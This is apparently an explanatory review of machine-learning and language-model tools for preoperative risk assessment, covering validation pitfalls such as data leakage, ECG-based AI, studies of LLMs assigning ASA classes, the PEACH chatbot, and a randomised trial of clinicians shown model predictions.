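Suppose that 50 of 1,000 past patients had a major complication. The model starts by giving everyone a 5% risk. On the scale that SORT uses before it converts to a probability, this is *z* = −2.944. The first tree asks whether the patient has heart failure and then whether she is anaemic. Of the 100 patients who have both, 20 had a complication, but the model expected only five. It calculates a correction for the group:

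correction = (observed − expected) / sum of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is each patient's current risk, so the correction is (20 − 5) / (100 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.16. The model adds only a fraction of this, say a tenth, because large steps would make it fit chance patterns in the data. The group's *z* rises to −2.63 and its risk to 6.7%. The next tree is fitted to the remaining error. Real software also shrinks the corrections for small groups, and developers choose the number of trees, their depth and the step size by trying combinations.

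Mrs Hall has both conditions, so she would be in that group. A regression formula would treat the two separately unless a statistician added a term for the combination.

The raw score may still be a poor estimate of a patient's risk. Developers often give extra weight to the few patients who came to harm, so that these cases influence the model enough, but this can push every score upwards. Nishino and colleagues corrected their scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the complication rate seen at that level, without ever mapping a higher score to a lower rate. Not every team does this, and in a mortality model running at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of death.

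The last step is to validate the model. Kotzé and colleagues used 80% of their Leeds data for training and split the rest equally between tuning and a final check. They divided the data by patient. Dividing by operation could have put someone who had two operations in both the training data and the final check, and the model might have done well partly because it had been trained on that patient's data. They then tested the finished model in Bradford. Nishino and colleagues trained on two hospitals and tested on a third, repeating this so that each hospital was the test site once. A harder test is to run the model on new patients as they arrive, which also shows whether the data are available in time.

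### Information from after the operation

A model can look better than it is if its training data include facts that nobody knows before surgery. This error, called leakage, is easy to make with hospital records because the finished record combines information from before and after the operation.

Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026) connected an existing UCLA model to the hospital's live records, as described in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model*. The original model used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925 on past patients. One input was the procedure code, which the live system could not use because the code was not available until after the operation.

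A code of this kind can reveal how the operation went. Suppose a surgeon plans to remove Mrs Hall's tumour, finds that it has spread, and only bypasses the blockage. Her final record may show a bypass. A model trained on such records could learn that bypass patients die more often, but it could not use that code to predict her risk the evening before surgery, when she is still booked for a removal.

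The live version used 32 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.870. Leakage cannot explain the whole fall. The team also dropped 24 timestamps and a field that gave unreliable locations for patients before surgery. The live system covered only inpatients at the larger of two hospitals, which treats sicker patients, and the analysis counted only each patient's first operation. Nobody can tell from these results how much each change contributed to the fall.

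Nishino and colleagues measured the effect of later information more cleanly, because they added it deliberately and labelled it. They built each model twice, first with 36 preoperative inputs and then with seven more: the length of the operation, three kinds of blood product given, fluid balance, and heart rate and blood pressure six hours after surgery. The AUROC of the XGBoost model rose from 0.791 to 0.817. When they excluded infection from the outcome, the AUROC of another tree-based model rose from 0.781 to 0.839. A developer who accidentally included such data in a "preoperative" model would report the higher figure, which no assessment clinic could achieve because it would not have those data before surgery.

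Even the preoperative set includes one doubtful item, the number of sites resected, which a surgeon may plan in advance but can be sure of only after the operation.

### The gain depends on the comparison

The largest reported gain comes from a tool that uses only an electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing of the heart's rhythm that the nurse arranged for Mrs Hall. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced ECG score for perioperative risk assessment in non-cardiac surgery* (Cho, 2026) applied it to past patients at a South Korean teaching hospital. The tool is a neural network, a model that learned patterns from many labelled examples, and it scored an image of each ECG from 0 to 100 for critical illness. Across 46,135 operations, 0.34% of patients died within 30 days.

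| Study | Outcome | Model's AUROC | Comparator's AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho | Death within 30 days | 0.909 | RCRI: 0.725 | 0.184 |
| Cho | Death within 30 days | 0.909 | ASA class: 0.886 | 0.023 |
| Wingert and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.870 | ASA class: 0.814 | 0.056 |
| Kotzé and colleagues | ASA class III or above | 0.85 | Regression, same data: 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Nishino and colleagues | Major complications | 0.791 | Regression, same data: 0.784 | 0.007 |

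The gap of 0.184 reflects the RCRI's limits as much as the ECG tool's performance. The index predicts heart complications, not death from any cause, and it leaves out age. When Cho compared the tool with the ASA class on the same patients, the gain was only 0.023, and the paper calls the two comparable.

The mix of emergency and planned operations also made prediction easier. *Multitask Artificial Intelligence–Based Electrocardiogram Tool for Preoperative Cardiac Testing in Noncardiac Surgery* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same operations to study death or an unplanned procedure to open a heart artery. Emergencies made up 6.1% of the operations but 78 of the 180 cases with this outcome. Any tool tested on these data succeeds partly by ranking emergency patients above those having planned surgery, as in SNAP-2, although Cho reports that performance held up within subgroups, including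 emergencies.

The software was also tested at the hospital that had supplied its training data, 47,194 earlier ECGs. Cho was one of its developers, Jang reported for Sportschosun. *Perioperative risk scores* makes a related criticism of PreOpNet, an earlier ECG algorithm. PreOpNet's developers tested it at outside hospitals but compared it with a rival only on data held back from PreOpNet's own development, which put the rival at a disadvantage. The Korean tool needs to be tested against the ASA class at another hospital.

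A high AUROC also doesn't mean the tool can safely rule out danger. The companion study combined eight of the software's other scores and classed 92.3% of cases as low-risk. Of these, 99.8% avoided both death and the procedure, but so did 99.6% of all patients. The low-risk group included 79 of the 180 patients who died or needed the procedure. Only 2.9% of the high-risk cases had either outcome.

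Choi, Kim and colleagues suggest that such a tool could reduce needless heart tests, since 91% of the low-risk patients who had scans or similar tests had no important abnormality. That is plausible, but 383 of the 892 abnormal results were in patients the tool classified as low-risk. Only one of these 383 patients died and none needed the unplanned procedure, but their doctors had seen the results and may have changed treatment because of them.

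### What a gain over the ASA class is worth

At UCLA, the difference of 0.056 looks more substantial, and the developers had deliberately left the ASA class out of the model. To see what it might mean on the wards, take 10,000 inpatients with the death rate of the live period, about 1.8%. Applying the published error rates gives these approximate numbers:

| | Model | ASA class |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 2,610 | 1,720 |
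| Deaths among those flagged | 153 | 121 |
| Deaths missed | 27 | 59 |
| Flags per death found | 17 | 14 |

The model flags 32 more of the 180 patients who died than the ASA class does, but it flags about 890 more patients overall. Each method used the cut-off that best balanced its own hits and false alarms. The share of patients flagged by ASA class matches the share in class IV or V. A stricter cut-off for the model would reduce false alarms but miss more deaths. The two methods were almost level on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.111 and 0.103), a measure that gives more weight to false alarms.

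In Leeds, Kotzé and colleagues trained their model to predict whether the anaesthetist on the day of surgery would choose ASA class I–II or III–V. Such a model imitates anaesthetists' classifications, so the team checked what happened to patients when it disagreed with the anaesthetist. The table gives deaths within 30 days among the Leeds operations held back from training.

| | Anaesthetist chose I–II | Anaesthetist chose III–V |
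|---|---|---|
| Model predicted I–II | 18 of 10,340 (0.2%) | 52 of 1,933 (2.7%) |
| Model predicted III–V | 15 of 829 (1.8%) | 111 of 2,192 (5.1%) |

Kotzé and colleagues conclude that outcomes matched the model's categories better than individual anaesthetists' judgement, but their table does not clearly support this. When the two disagreed, patients rated sicker by the anaesthetist died more often (2.7%) than those rated sicker by the model (1.8%), though chance could explain the difference. A better reading is that each assessment contains information the other lacks. Wong and colleagues found the same when they combined SORT with clinicians' estimates.

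A model that imitates the ASA class can still be useful if it saves clinicians time. It is meant to identify low-risk patients for a shorter assessment. In Bradford, 95% of the patients the model classified as low-risk were in class I or II. But 81.5% of all patients with a recorded class were in those two classes, so labelling everyone low-risk would have been right 81.5% of the time.

The published rates imply that the model correctly identified about 1,370 of 1,987 low-risk patients and wrongly labelled about 70 of the 450 others low-risk. Whether 70 errors are acceptable depends on whether anyone checks the patients before surgery is booked. A nurse's phone call might catch most of the errors. Bradford had also recorded the class electronically for only 2,437 of its 67,878 patients, and the researchers warn that this group may not be typical.

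The model also kept its accuracy in Leeds when the team removed the proposed operation from its inputs, so a family doctor could, in principle, run it before referral. SORT cannot be run that early because it needs both the operation and the ASA class.

### When regression does almost as well

The Japanese study is the clearest case of machine learning adding little. With the same 36 preoperative inputs, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.784, against 0.788 and 0.791 for two kinds of boosted trees. The confidence intervals overlap, and the study did not formally test the difference. Adding the seven later measurements raised every model's AUROC by about 0.025, more than switching from logistic regression to boosted trees did.

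The reason may lie in the inputs that mattered most, which included albumin (a blood protein that falls with illness and poor nutrition), cancer, markers of inflammation, haemoglobin and the ASA class. Low albumin tends to raise the risk of complications whatever else is wrong with the patient, and a regression formula can describe that kind of effect well. Tree-based models have an advantage when the effect of one input depends strongly on another.

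In Leeds, XGBoost beat regression by a wider margin, 0.85 to 0.81. Kotzé and colleagues still call the two clinically similar, and they cite a systematic review that found no benefit from machine learning over regression. Hospitals using their system can choose either model.

Regression is often easier to explain, but here it mostly lost that advantage. The team had already turned medicines and operations into long lists of numbers, so a clinician could not trace a patient's estimate from either version back to a few weights, as one can with SORT.

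None of these comparisons tested a model and SORT on the same patients. The Leeds mortality model had an AUROC of 0.87 in Bradford, which its developers describe as similar to SORT's, and it didn't need an ASA class. But AUROCs from different groups of patients are a weak basis for comparison, as the gap between the AUROCs for emergency and planned surgery shows. Kotzé and colleagues also cite a 2023 systematic review of mortality tools in which SORT had the best combination of usability and performance.

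### New hospitals, and what reviewers find

The Leeds mortality model overestimated deaths in Bradford, only about ten miles away. Calibration also varied between the three Japanese hospitals, even though they belong to one medical school. When the researchers trained the models on two hospitals and tested them on the one left out, the models generally overestimated risk at two of the hospitals. At the other hospital, two of the models that used the later measurements predicted risks close to the observed rates, but the regression version did not.

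Models held up better over time than they did at other hospitals. Nishino and colleagues also trained models on stays from 2021 to 2023 and tested them, without updating, on stays from January 2024 to March 2025. Calibration was close to ideal. This suggests that a hospital may do better with a model fitted to its own patients than with one from elsewhere, and Kotzé and colleagues conclude something similar. However, fifteen months is a short test, since SORT's predicted risks took years to drift.

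Wingert and colleagues describe how updating a model could also put patients at risk. If clinicians responded to its warnings and prevented deaths, the model would seem to overestimate risk. If its developers then recalibrated it on the new data, it might stop flagging the kind of patients the warnings had helped, and clinicians might stop giving them extra care.

Kotzé and colleagues cite a 2024 systematic review by Arina and colleagues, which concluded that machine learning around surgery was still at an early stage. Few models had been externally validated, and fewer still had been tested in a prospective study. The models used between 31 and 285 inputs, which makes many of them hard to run without a direct connection to the patient's electronic record.

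*Artificial intelligence-enabled clinical decision support systems in preadmission testing* (Chinn, Nemeh and Chinn, 2026) reviewed 56 reports published from 2020 to 2025. It found that most of the work was retrospective and done at single hospitals, and that external validation and use in clinics were rare. The reports vary widely, covering software that looks for signs of cancer spread on scans as well as models of surgical risk, and the reviewers did not grade each study's risk of bias. The review is a fair guide to how mature the field is, but it cannot show how accurate a particular model will be.

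Poor validation in research papers matters more when companies sell the resulting models. Kotzé and colleagues point out that large American suppliers of medical record systems have installed proprietary prediction models without external validation. One of these, a widely used sepsis model, performed poorly when outside researchers tested it.

A well-validated model may still leave the clinician unsure what to do. The UCLA system put high-risk inpatients on a list for an anaesthetist to review, and the researchers saw no significant change in deaths. They note that a high predicted risk of death often doesn't tell clinicians which treatment to give, and they expect models to be more useful when they predict outcomes that clinicians know how to prevent.

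## Can language models assess fitness for surgery?

Current language models usually choose the same ASA class as most anaesthetists when given a complete written summary of the patient. A study published in April 2025 tested them directly on whether patients were fit for surgery. The best system answered correctly more often than eight doctors did, but the study used only 14 cases. Agreement with doctors falls when records are missing and is often lower for patients with serious heart disease. Most of this research compares the models' answers with doctors' opinions, not with what happened to the patients.

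### From notes and guidelines to an assessment

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on patterns learned in training and on the prompt, which contains the question and any accompanying instructions and documents. Training covers medicine in general but may not include a particular hospital's rule on when to stop a diabetes drug, and the model can state a wrong rule as fluently as a right one. Retrieval-augmented generation addresses this by finding the relevant passages in the hospital's guidelines and adding them to the prompt.

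Ke, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation for 10 large language models and its generalizability*, built systems of this kind. The preprint, which Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) posted under almost the same title, describes the steps. Software first turns the guidelines into plain text and cuts them into chunks. It then converts each chunk into a list of numbers, as the Leeds team did with the names of medicines. The software converts the query in the same way and looks for the chunks closest to it in meaning. A common measure of closeness between a query *q* and a chunk *d* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

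similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

For Mrs Hall, a good search would return passages on heart failure, anaemia and bowel surgery. But a chunk can lose its meaning when the software separates it from the surrounding text. "Stop three days before surgery" is useless if the drug's name was in the previous line. Ke and colleagues therefore stored the chunks in a tree. When a search found enough small chunks from one part of a document, the software supplied the whole part. Most models received up to 30 passages, but the Llama 2 models, which could process less text at once, received ten.

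The researchers prompted the model to act as an anaesthetist seeing the patient two weeks before the operation. They asked for fasting and medicine instructions, any treatment needed first, and a decision on whether to delay surgery. They also told the model that its instructions were final and that it must not give uncertain answers. The models took 15 to 20 seconds to reply, compared with about ten minutes for a doctor. Unlike SORT, the system did not calculate a probability of death.

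### Fourteen patients and eight doctors

The ten models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and five versions of Llama, so the results are for models from 2024 or earlier. The team tested each model without added guidelines, with 35 guidelines from a Singapore hospital, and with 23 international ones. The 14 cases came from real clinic notes. Four junior doctors and four senior anaesthetists, from Singapore, Taiwan and the United States, judged the same cases. The team compared 3,234 model answers with 448 human ones, covering fitness and the other instructions.

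The team counted an answer on fitness as correct if it matched two experienced anaesthetists' interpretation of the guidelines. Where the evidence was divided, such as on whether to stop some blood pressure drugs, they accepted either answer. They chose cases in which the guidance on postponing surgery was clear.

One patient was a 38-year-old woman due for nose and sinus surgery. She had severe sleep apnoea, asthma and poorly controlled diabetes, and had not seen an outpatient doctor for more than a year. GPT-4 with the international guidelines gave the expected answer, which was to delay surgery and improve her blood sugar. But it also told her to ask her endocrinologist about her diabetes medicines, although her notes mentioned no endocrinologist and listed no medicine except an inhaler. The study reports no hallucinations for this system, but it used the word to mean critical errors,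 such as a wrong dose or wrong fasting instructions.

| Who judged fitness | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with international guidelines | 96.4% |
| GPT-4 with Singapore guidelines | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92.9% |
| Eight doctors | 86.6% |

The difference between the best system and the doctors was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016), but that test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The team picked this system from about 30 combinations of model and guidelines, then ran it several more times on the same 14 patients. Repeated runs show whether a system's answers are consistent, but they do not increase the number of patients tested.

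The preprint also reports a false-negative rate of 62.5% for the doctors and 25% for the best system, presumably the share of answers about patients who needed a delay that wrongly called them fit. If so, at most two of the 14 patients needed a delay, because the system was wrong in only 3.6% of its answers and those errors included a quarter of its answers about such patients. Calling everybody fit would have been right for at least 12 patients, or 85.7%, which is almost the doctors' score. Much of the system's advantage may come from its answers about two patients, one of them the woman with diabetes.

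Retrieval added little to GPT-4's accuracy on fitness for surgery, which was about the same with the Singapore guidelines as without them. Retrieval helped more in deciding whether a nurse or a doctor should see the patient, where accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the extra text raised the hallucination rate from 12.8% to 48.6% with one set of guidelines and to 32.9% with the other.

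On the remaining instructions, neither side was clearly better. The best system identified the treatment a patient needed before surgery more often than the junior doctors did (71% against 55%), but the doctors gave better medicine instructions (98% against 91%). Ke and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions can be harder than the cases in their study, especially when a patient, like Mrs Hall, has cancer.

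### The PEACH chatbot in silent use

Many of the same researchers then built PEACH, a chatbot for the assessment clinic at Singapore General Hospital. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)*, Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested it on real questions. PEACH used Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside a secure system run by the Singapore government. Staff pasted in a patient's notes and asked a question. PEACH could summarise the patient's problems, draft a letter or a care plan, and advise whether a phone assessment was enough.

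The PEACH team condensed the clinic's 35 protocols from more than 400 pages to 35,634 words and gave the model the full condensed text instead of using retrieval. This removed the risk that a search would miss the right passage, but it made the answers depend heavily on how staff had worded the condensed text.

Five nurses and five junior doctors took part in the silent test. They made each decision in the usual way before they asked PEACH, so its answer could not affect the patient. They asked 80 questions, and the team put each one to the chatbot three times, producing 240 outputs. Of the 80 questions, 46 were general, 22 asked for a list of the patient's problems, and only 12 asked for a plan to manage the patient.

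Anaesthetists graded the outputs against the hospital's protocols, then against international guidelines and, where neither gave an answer, by discussion. They judged 232 of the 240 accurate (96.7%). PEACH agreed with the senior anaesthetist in 53 of the 58 cases where a comparison was possible. The errors were these:

| Question | What PEACH got wrong | Outputs affected | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
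| How to prepare a patient taking empagliflozin for diabetes | Stopped it one day before surgery instead of three | 3 | Major |
| Whether to stop methotrexate in well-controlled arthritis | Said to stop it | 2 | Moderate |
| Phone assessment for a patient with an unclear heart history | Said it was suitable | 1 | Major |
| Phone assessment for a patient with uncontrolled blood pressure | Said it was suitable | 1 | Moderate |
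| Whether a patient needed a heart tracing, with too few details | Recommended one without asking for more information | 1 | Minor |
| Phone assessment for a patient with a worn neck | Rightly said no, but left out the neck X-ray | 1 | Minimal |
| Spinal anaesthesia after rectal surgery | Rightly allowed it, but gave a faulty reason for preferring a general anaesthetic | 1 | Minimal |

The team classed the errors in the first five rows as hallucinations, because they could harm a patient, and those in the last two rows as deviations. The first five rows add up to eight outputs (3.3%), which matches the number of inaccurate answers, but the paper gives the hallucination rate as four in 240 (1.7%).

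The empagliflozin error came from the wording of a protocol. Drugs in this family can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood even when blood sugar looks normal. The protocol's instruction to stop the whole family for three days named only a related drug, dapagliflozin, as an example. After the team added empagliflozin by name, PEACH answered correctly all three times, and overall accuracy rose to 97.9%. The team checked the change on the same question that had exposed the problem, so the higher figure doesn't show whether the protocols have other gaps.

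The two wrong answers about phone assessment are the most relevant to fitness for surgery, because either could have let a patient skip an examination that might have changed the plan.

Two junior doctors also rated whether each answer would help them decide better or faster. According to the paper's summary, PEACH sped up decisions in 95% of cases, but that figure includes neutral ratings.

### A trial of the time it saved

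In *Clinical and economic impact of a large language model in perioperative medicine*, Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised crossover trial in which doctors worked both with and without the chatbot PEACH. The main result was that PEACH did not significantly reduce the time doctors spent on documentation.

Doctors did finish 5.77 minutes sooner for patients of moderate complexity, and experienced doctors saved 4.6 minutes. Because the trial found no overall time saving, these subgroup results need to be confirmed in another trial. Reviewers preferred the notes written with PEACH in 57.1% of cases. An economic model projected that the hospital would save about 197,500 Singapore dollars a year, but nobody has observed that saving.

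The critical review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* identifies two weaknesses in the trial's design. Only 14 doctors handled its 272 patient encounters, so the encounters were not fully independent. In 26 cases, doctors did not use PEACH on a day when they were supposed to have it, and the researchers counted those cases in the comparison group, which undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. PEACH would look slower than it was if doctors skipped it for easy patients, because the comparison group would gain quick cases, and faster than it was if they skipped it when a case was already taking too long.

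Singapore General Hospital's *SGH-grown PEACH keeps patients safe* (2025) presents the trial more favourably. The press release reports the saving of nearly six minutes for medium-complexity patients and a projected saving of more than 600 junior doctor-hours a year, but omits the overall result. It also says that doctors used PEACH mainly for complex cases, which makes the first of the two explanations more plausible. However, the trial concerned paperwork, and writing a note faster would not show that the decision in it was better.

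The same review discusses a larger, real-world test of another tool, which identifies surgical patients whose care a physician should share. In that 2026 study, the tool ran on 6,193 cases. Doctors gave feedback on only 1,077, and among those the tool flagged 94% of the patients the doctors thought needed shared care. The doctors could see the tool's recommendation before giving their own view, so some of the agreement may reflect its influence.

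### Kappa, and what a missing record does

Most other studies ask a narrower question, whether a model assigns the same ASA class as a doctor. When most patients fall into the same group, as they did in Bradford, a simple percentage of agreement can flatter the model. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of patients on whom the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on whom they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each class. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By one common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect.

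*GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at a Taiwanese hospital on 600 patients who had surgery in early 2025, using kappa to measure agreement. The researchers ran the system twice on each patient, with and without records from Taiwan's National Health Insurance, and removed any ASA class that a doctor had written in the notes.

| ASA class | Doctors | GPT-4o with insurance records | GPT-4o without them |
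|---|---|---|---|
| I | 39 | 37 | 140 |
| II | 498 | 497 | 409 |
| III | 57 | 62 | 48 |
| IV | 6 | 4 | 3 |

With the insurance records, chance agreement was already high:

*p*ₑ = (39 × 37 + 498 × 497 + 57 × 62 + 6 × 4) / 600² = 0.701

The study reports a kappa of 0.883, which means the system and the doctors agreed on about 96.5% of patients. Without the records, kappa fell to 0.518, which means they agreed on about 80%. Putting all 600 patients in class II would have matched the doctors on 83% of them, with a kappa of 0.

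The errors also tended to underestimate illness, which is dangerous. Without the insurance records, the system put 140 patients in the healthiest class, where doctors had put 39. As with the missing medicines in Leeds, the model could not tell whether a disease was absent or just unrecorded, but an anaesthetist can ask the patient.

Even the higher figure should be read with some caution. At the hospital, the system writes its report overnight, and anaesthetists can read it before they sign their own assessment. If they did so for these patients, some of the agreement came from the report's influence on them.

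Lin and colleagues also checked one of the system's predictions, the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, against what happened. The system had almost always agreed with doctors on the ASA class, but of the 49 patients who had nausea or vomiting, it had rated 17 as high-risk and 27 as low-risk. Missing information may again be part of the reason, since non-smokers have a higher risk of nausea and staff had documented non-smoking for only 26 of the 600 patients.

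### Agreement with many doctors, and with two

The vignette study by Soerensen and colleagues included far more doctors. In November 2025, 228 anaesthetists from Denmark, England and India classified 20 short written cases, and the researchers used the most common answer to each as the reference. In January 2026 they gave the same cases to four AI services, nine times each. ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference in 18 cases, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in 17, and Perplexity in 15. With only 20 cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

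Every model matched the reference more often than a typical anaesthetist did. The reference was the class that anaesthetists chose most often, and on average about 62% of them chose it. Not every mismatch was clearly an error. In one case, 54% of anaesthetists chose class III and 35% chose class IV, and three models were marked wrong for choosing IV.

The anaesthetists could also say that they needed more information or wanted to see the patient. For one case, half of them wanted to see the patient, but ChatGPT almost never chose either option and the other three models never did. Claude never chose either option for any of the 20 cases.

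Claude also gave the same class every time, including in the three cases where it differed from the reference. Language models are often more consistent than doctors. In the silent test of PEACH, kappa was 0.772 to 0.893 between repeated runs, compared with 0.610 to 0.784 between senior anaesthetists. But PEACH gave the wrong advice on empagliflozin all three times. A consistent error can affect every patient who takes the drug, without the disagreement that might prompt two doctors to check.

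In *Evaluation of Small and Large Language Models*, Di Maio, Stopper and colleagues (2026) studied 101 real patients in Milan having planned or emergency orthopaedic surgery, mostly hip and knee replacements. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement of two classes more than a disagreement of one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.884 against the reference, while the two clinicians scored 0.713 against each other. But the reference was the average of those two clinicians' ratings, and a model whose ratings fall between theirs will naturally be closer to the average than they are to each other. Against each clinician separately, GPT-5.2 scored 0.840 and 0.792.

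Those results are still strong, but both clinicians were orthopaedic surgeons within two years of finishing specialist training, and none of the patients was in class IV or V. Scores also depended heavily on the model. Three models that a hospital can run on its own computers, without sending patients' notes elsewhere, scored between 0.369 and 0.587.

None of these studies checked, as Kotzé and colleagues did in Leeds, whether patients died or had complications more often when the model gave a higher ASA class than the doctor. We therefore cannot tell which was right when they disagreed. Even a correct ASA class would not settle whether the patient was fit for the operation.

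### Patients with serious heart disease

Mrs Hall's heart failure makes her a harder case than most of the patients in Taiwan and Milan. In a 2024 study of 2,851 patients, Turan and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed closely with anaesthetists overall but was less accurate for class IV patients. Their study is one of those assessed in *Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots*.

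In *Evaluation of the reliability of large language models for ASA-PS classification*, Iwabu, Juri and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 32 patients who had heart or blood vessel surgery in Osaka. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, each in a fast and a slower "thinking" mode, matched a panel of five specialists in 59% to 75% of cases. Two trainees with six months' experience of anaesthesia matched the panel in 42%. The thinking modes did no better than the fast ones. GPT-5.2 put 63% of the patients in class IV in fast mode but only 19% in thinking mode, so changing one setting could greatly alter how sick a hospital's patients appear.

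The researchers had also done part of the task beforehand. Their summary of each patient always included certain facts but listed other test results only if they were abnormal, so someone had already searched the record and decided which findings stood out. The researchers also excluded rare diseases to protect patients' identities, though a second opinion might help most with those diseases.

*An exploratory study of large language models in preoperative anesthesia assessment* (Ping, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on patients more like Mrs Hall, 41 people with heart disease who were due for other kinds of surgery. In October 2025 the researchers gave ChatGPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok-3 written summaries of the patients, without any guidelines, and compared the models' answers with those of five senior anaesthetists.

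| | ChatGPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ASA class as the experts | 58.5% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Same Revised Cardiac Risk Index | 46.3% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| Same type of anaesthetic | 85.4% | 87.8% | 85.4% |
| Patients sent to intensive care (experts: 22.0%) | 85.3% | 90.2% | 73.2% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the index is only a short checklist. ChatGPT often added points for conditions that are not on the list, such as high blood pressure. A short program would not make that mistake, so a hospital would do better to use the model to find the facts in the notes and ordinary software to calculate the score.

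Raw agreement is also misleading in the third row, because the experts chose a general anaesthetic for 35 of the 41 patients. A model could score 85.4% by recommending one every time. DeepSeek had the highest agreement, 87.8%, but a kappa of only 0.285.

The three models each recommended intensive care for 30 to 37 patients, while the experts recommended it for nine. Of the 34 patients who had their operation, three went to intensive care.

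The study's experts recommended intensive care for nine of the 41 patients but for only two of the 34 who had surgery, so all seven patients whose operations did not go ahead must have been among those nine. Whatever stopped those operations, these were probably the patients for whom the decision to operate was hardest. The researchers asked the models how to anaesthetise these patients and where they should recover, but not whether they should have the operation.

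### Tests of newer models

The newest models in the ASA studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, tested in January 2026. Studies of related tasks have begun to use later models. *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* (Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Chinese models on 100 invented cases about managing blood-thinning drugs around planned surgery. Some cases had no clear answer, and the prompt included a European guideline. This task is closer to the difficult part of an anaesthetist's work than assigning an ASA class, but it covers only decisions about medicines.

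No published study seems to have tested late-2026 models on assessing fitness itself. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4 did on the 14 Singapore cases, but those cases leave almost no room to measure an improvement because GPT-4 already scored 96.4%. A more useful test would include many patients who should not go ahead with surgery, give the model the hospital's unedited records, and follow the patients afterwards.

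## Do AI estimates improve clinicians' judgements and patients' outcomes?

A tool can predict risk accurately without helping clinicians or patients. In a randomised trial of 5,071 surgical patients, clinicians who saw a model's predictions gave estimates closer to the model's but did not predict deaths significantly better. At a Danish hospital, severe complications after bowel cancer surgery became less common after the hospital began using a model to help plan patients' care, but it introduced new treatment programmes at the same time. A trial that could separate the two effects is still enrolling patients.

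A prediction can help Mrs Hall only if it is accurate, it changes what her anaesthetist or surgeon thinks, their new opinion changes her care, and the changed care works. Some of the benefit is lost at each step. Suppose 100 patients are heading for a serious complication and a tool flags 80 of them. Clinicians had already recognised 50 of those 80. They believe the warning for 20 of the other 30, and they have something useful to offer 15 of those 20. If the treatment works in a third of cases, five patients avoid a complication because of the tool.

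Most research on these tools stops at the first step. The UCLA system's developers went further but found no significant change in deaths. PEACH's trial measured the time doctors spent on notes, which is not one of the four steps.

### What clinicians did with a model's predictions

The Perioperative ORACLE trial, at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, tested the second step. Anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists in a control room reviewed operations going on elsewhere in the building. Early in an operation, the reviewer read the patient's electronic record and rated the risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within seven days, each on a five-point scale from very low to very high.

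Software determined at random whether the reviewer would also see machine-learning predictions. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the display, which gave a probability for each outcome, such as a 4.5% chance of kidney injury, and listed the facts about the patient that contributed most. Each fact had a Shapley value, its share of the gap between this patient's prediction and the average one. The designers left out confidence intervals because most clinicians they consulted said the intervals would be overwhelming.

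The team retrained the models in February 2022, using gradient-boosted trees and recent records from the same hospital. The models performed well on 16,891 patients held back from training, with an AUROC of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) gives the results for the 5,071 patients, whom 89 clinicians assessed.

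| | With predictions | Without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (weighted kappa) | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Clinicians' AUROC for death | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Clinicians' AUROC for kidney injury | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

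The predictions changed clinicians' ratings (first two rows) but did not clearly make them more accurate (last two rows). The *p*-value was 0.76 for death and 0.06 for kidney injury. Because the trial had two main outcomes, its plan required the smaller *p*-value to be below 0.025.

The published paper concludes that machine learning did not improve clinicians' performance. An earlier version, *Effect of Machine Learning on Anaesthesiology Clinician Prediction of Postoperative Complications* (2024), says only that performance was not significantly different, which is the safer reading. Fritz and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of 0.07 would matter in practice. The interval for death runs from a loss of that size to a somewhat larger gain, so the trial rules out very little. Only 98 patients died. The published percentages imply that the results included about 4,450 patients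 for death and about 4,050 for kidney injury, fewer than the 4,500 planned.

The results look more promising for kidney injury than for death, because clinicians' agreement with the model and their accuracy both rose more. One would expect this if the model predicted kidney injury more accurately than the clinicians did and they partly adopted its estimates. A larger trial might confirm this.

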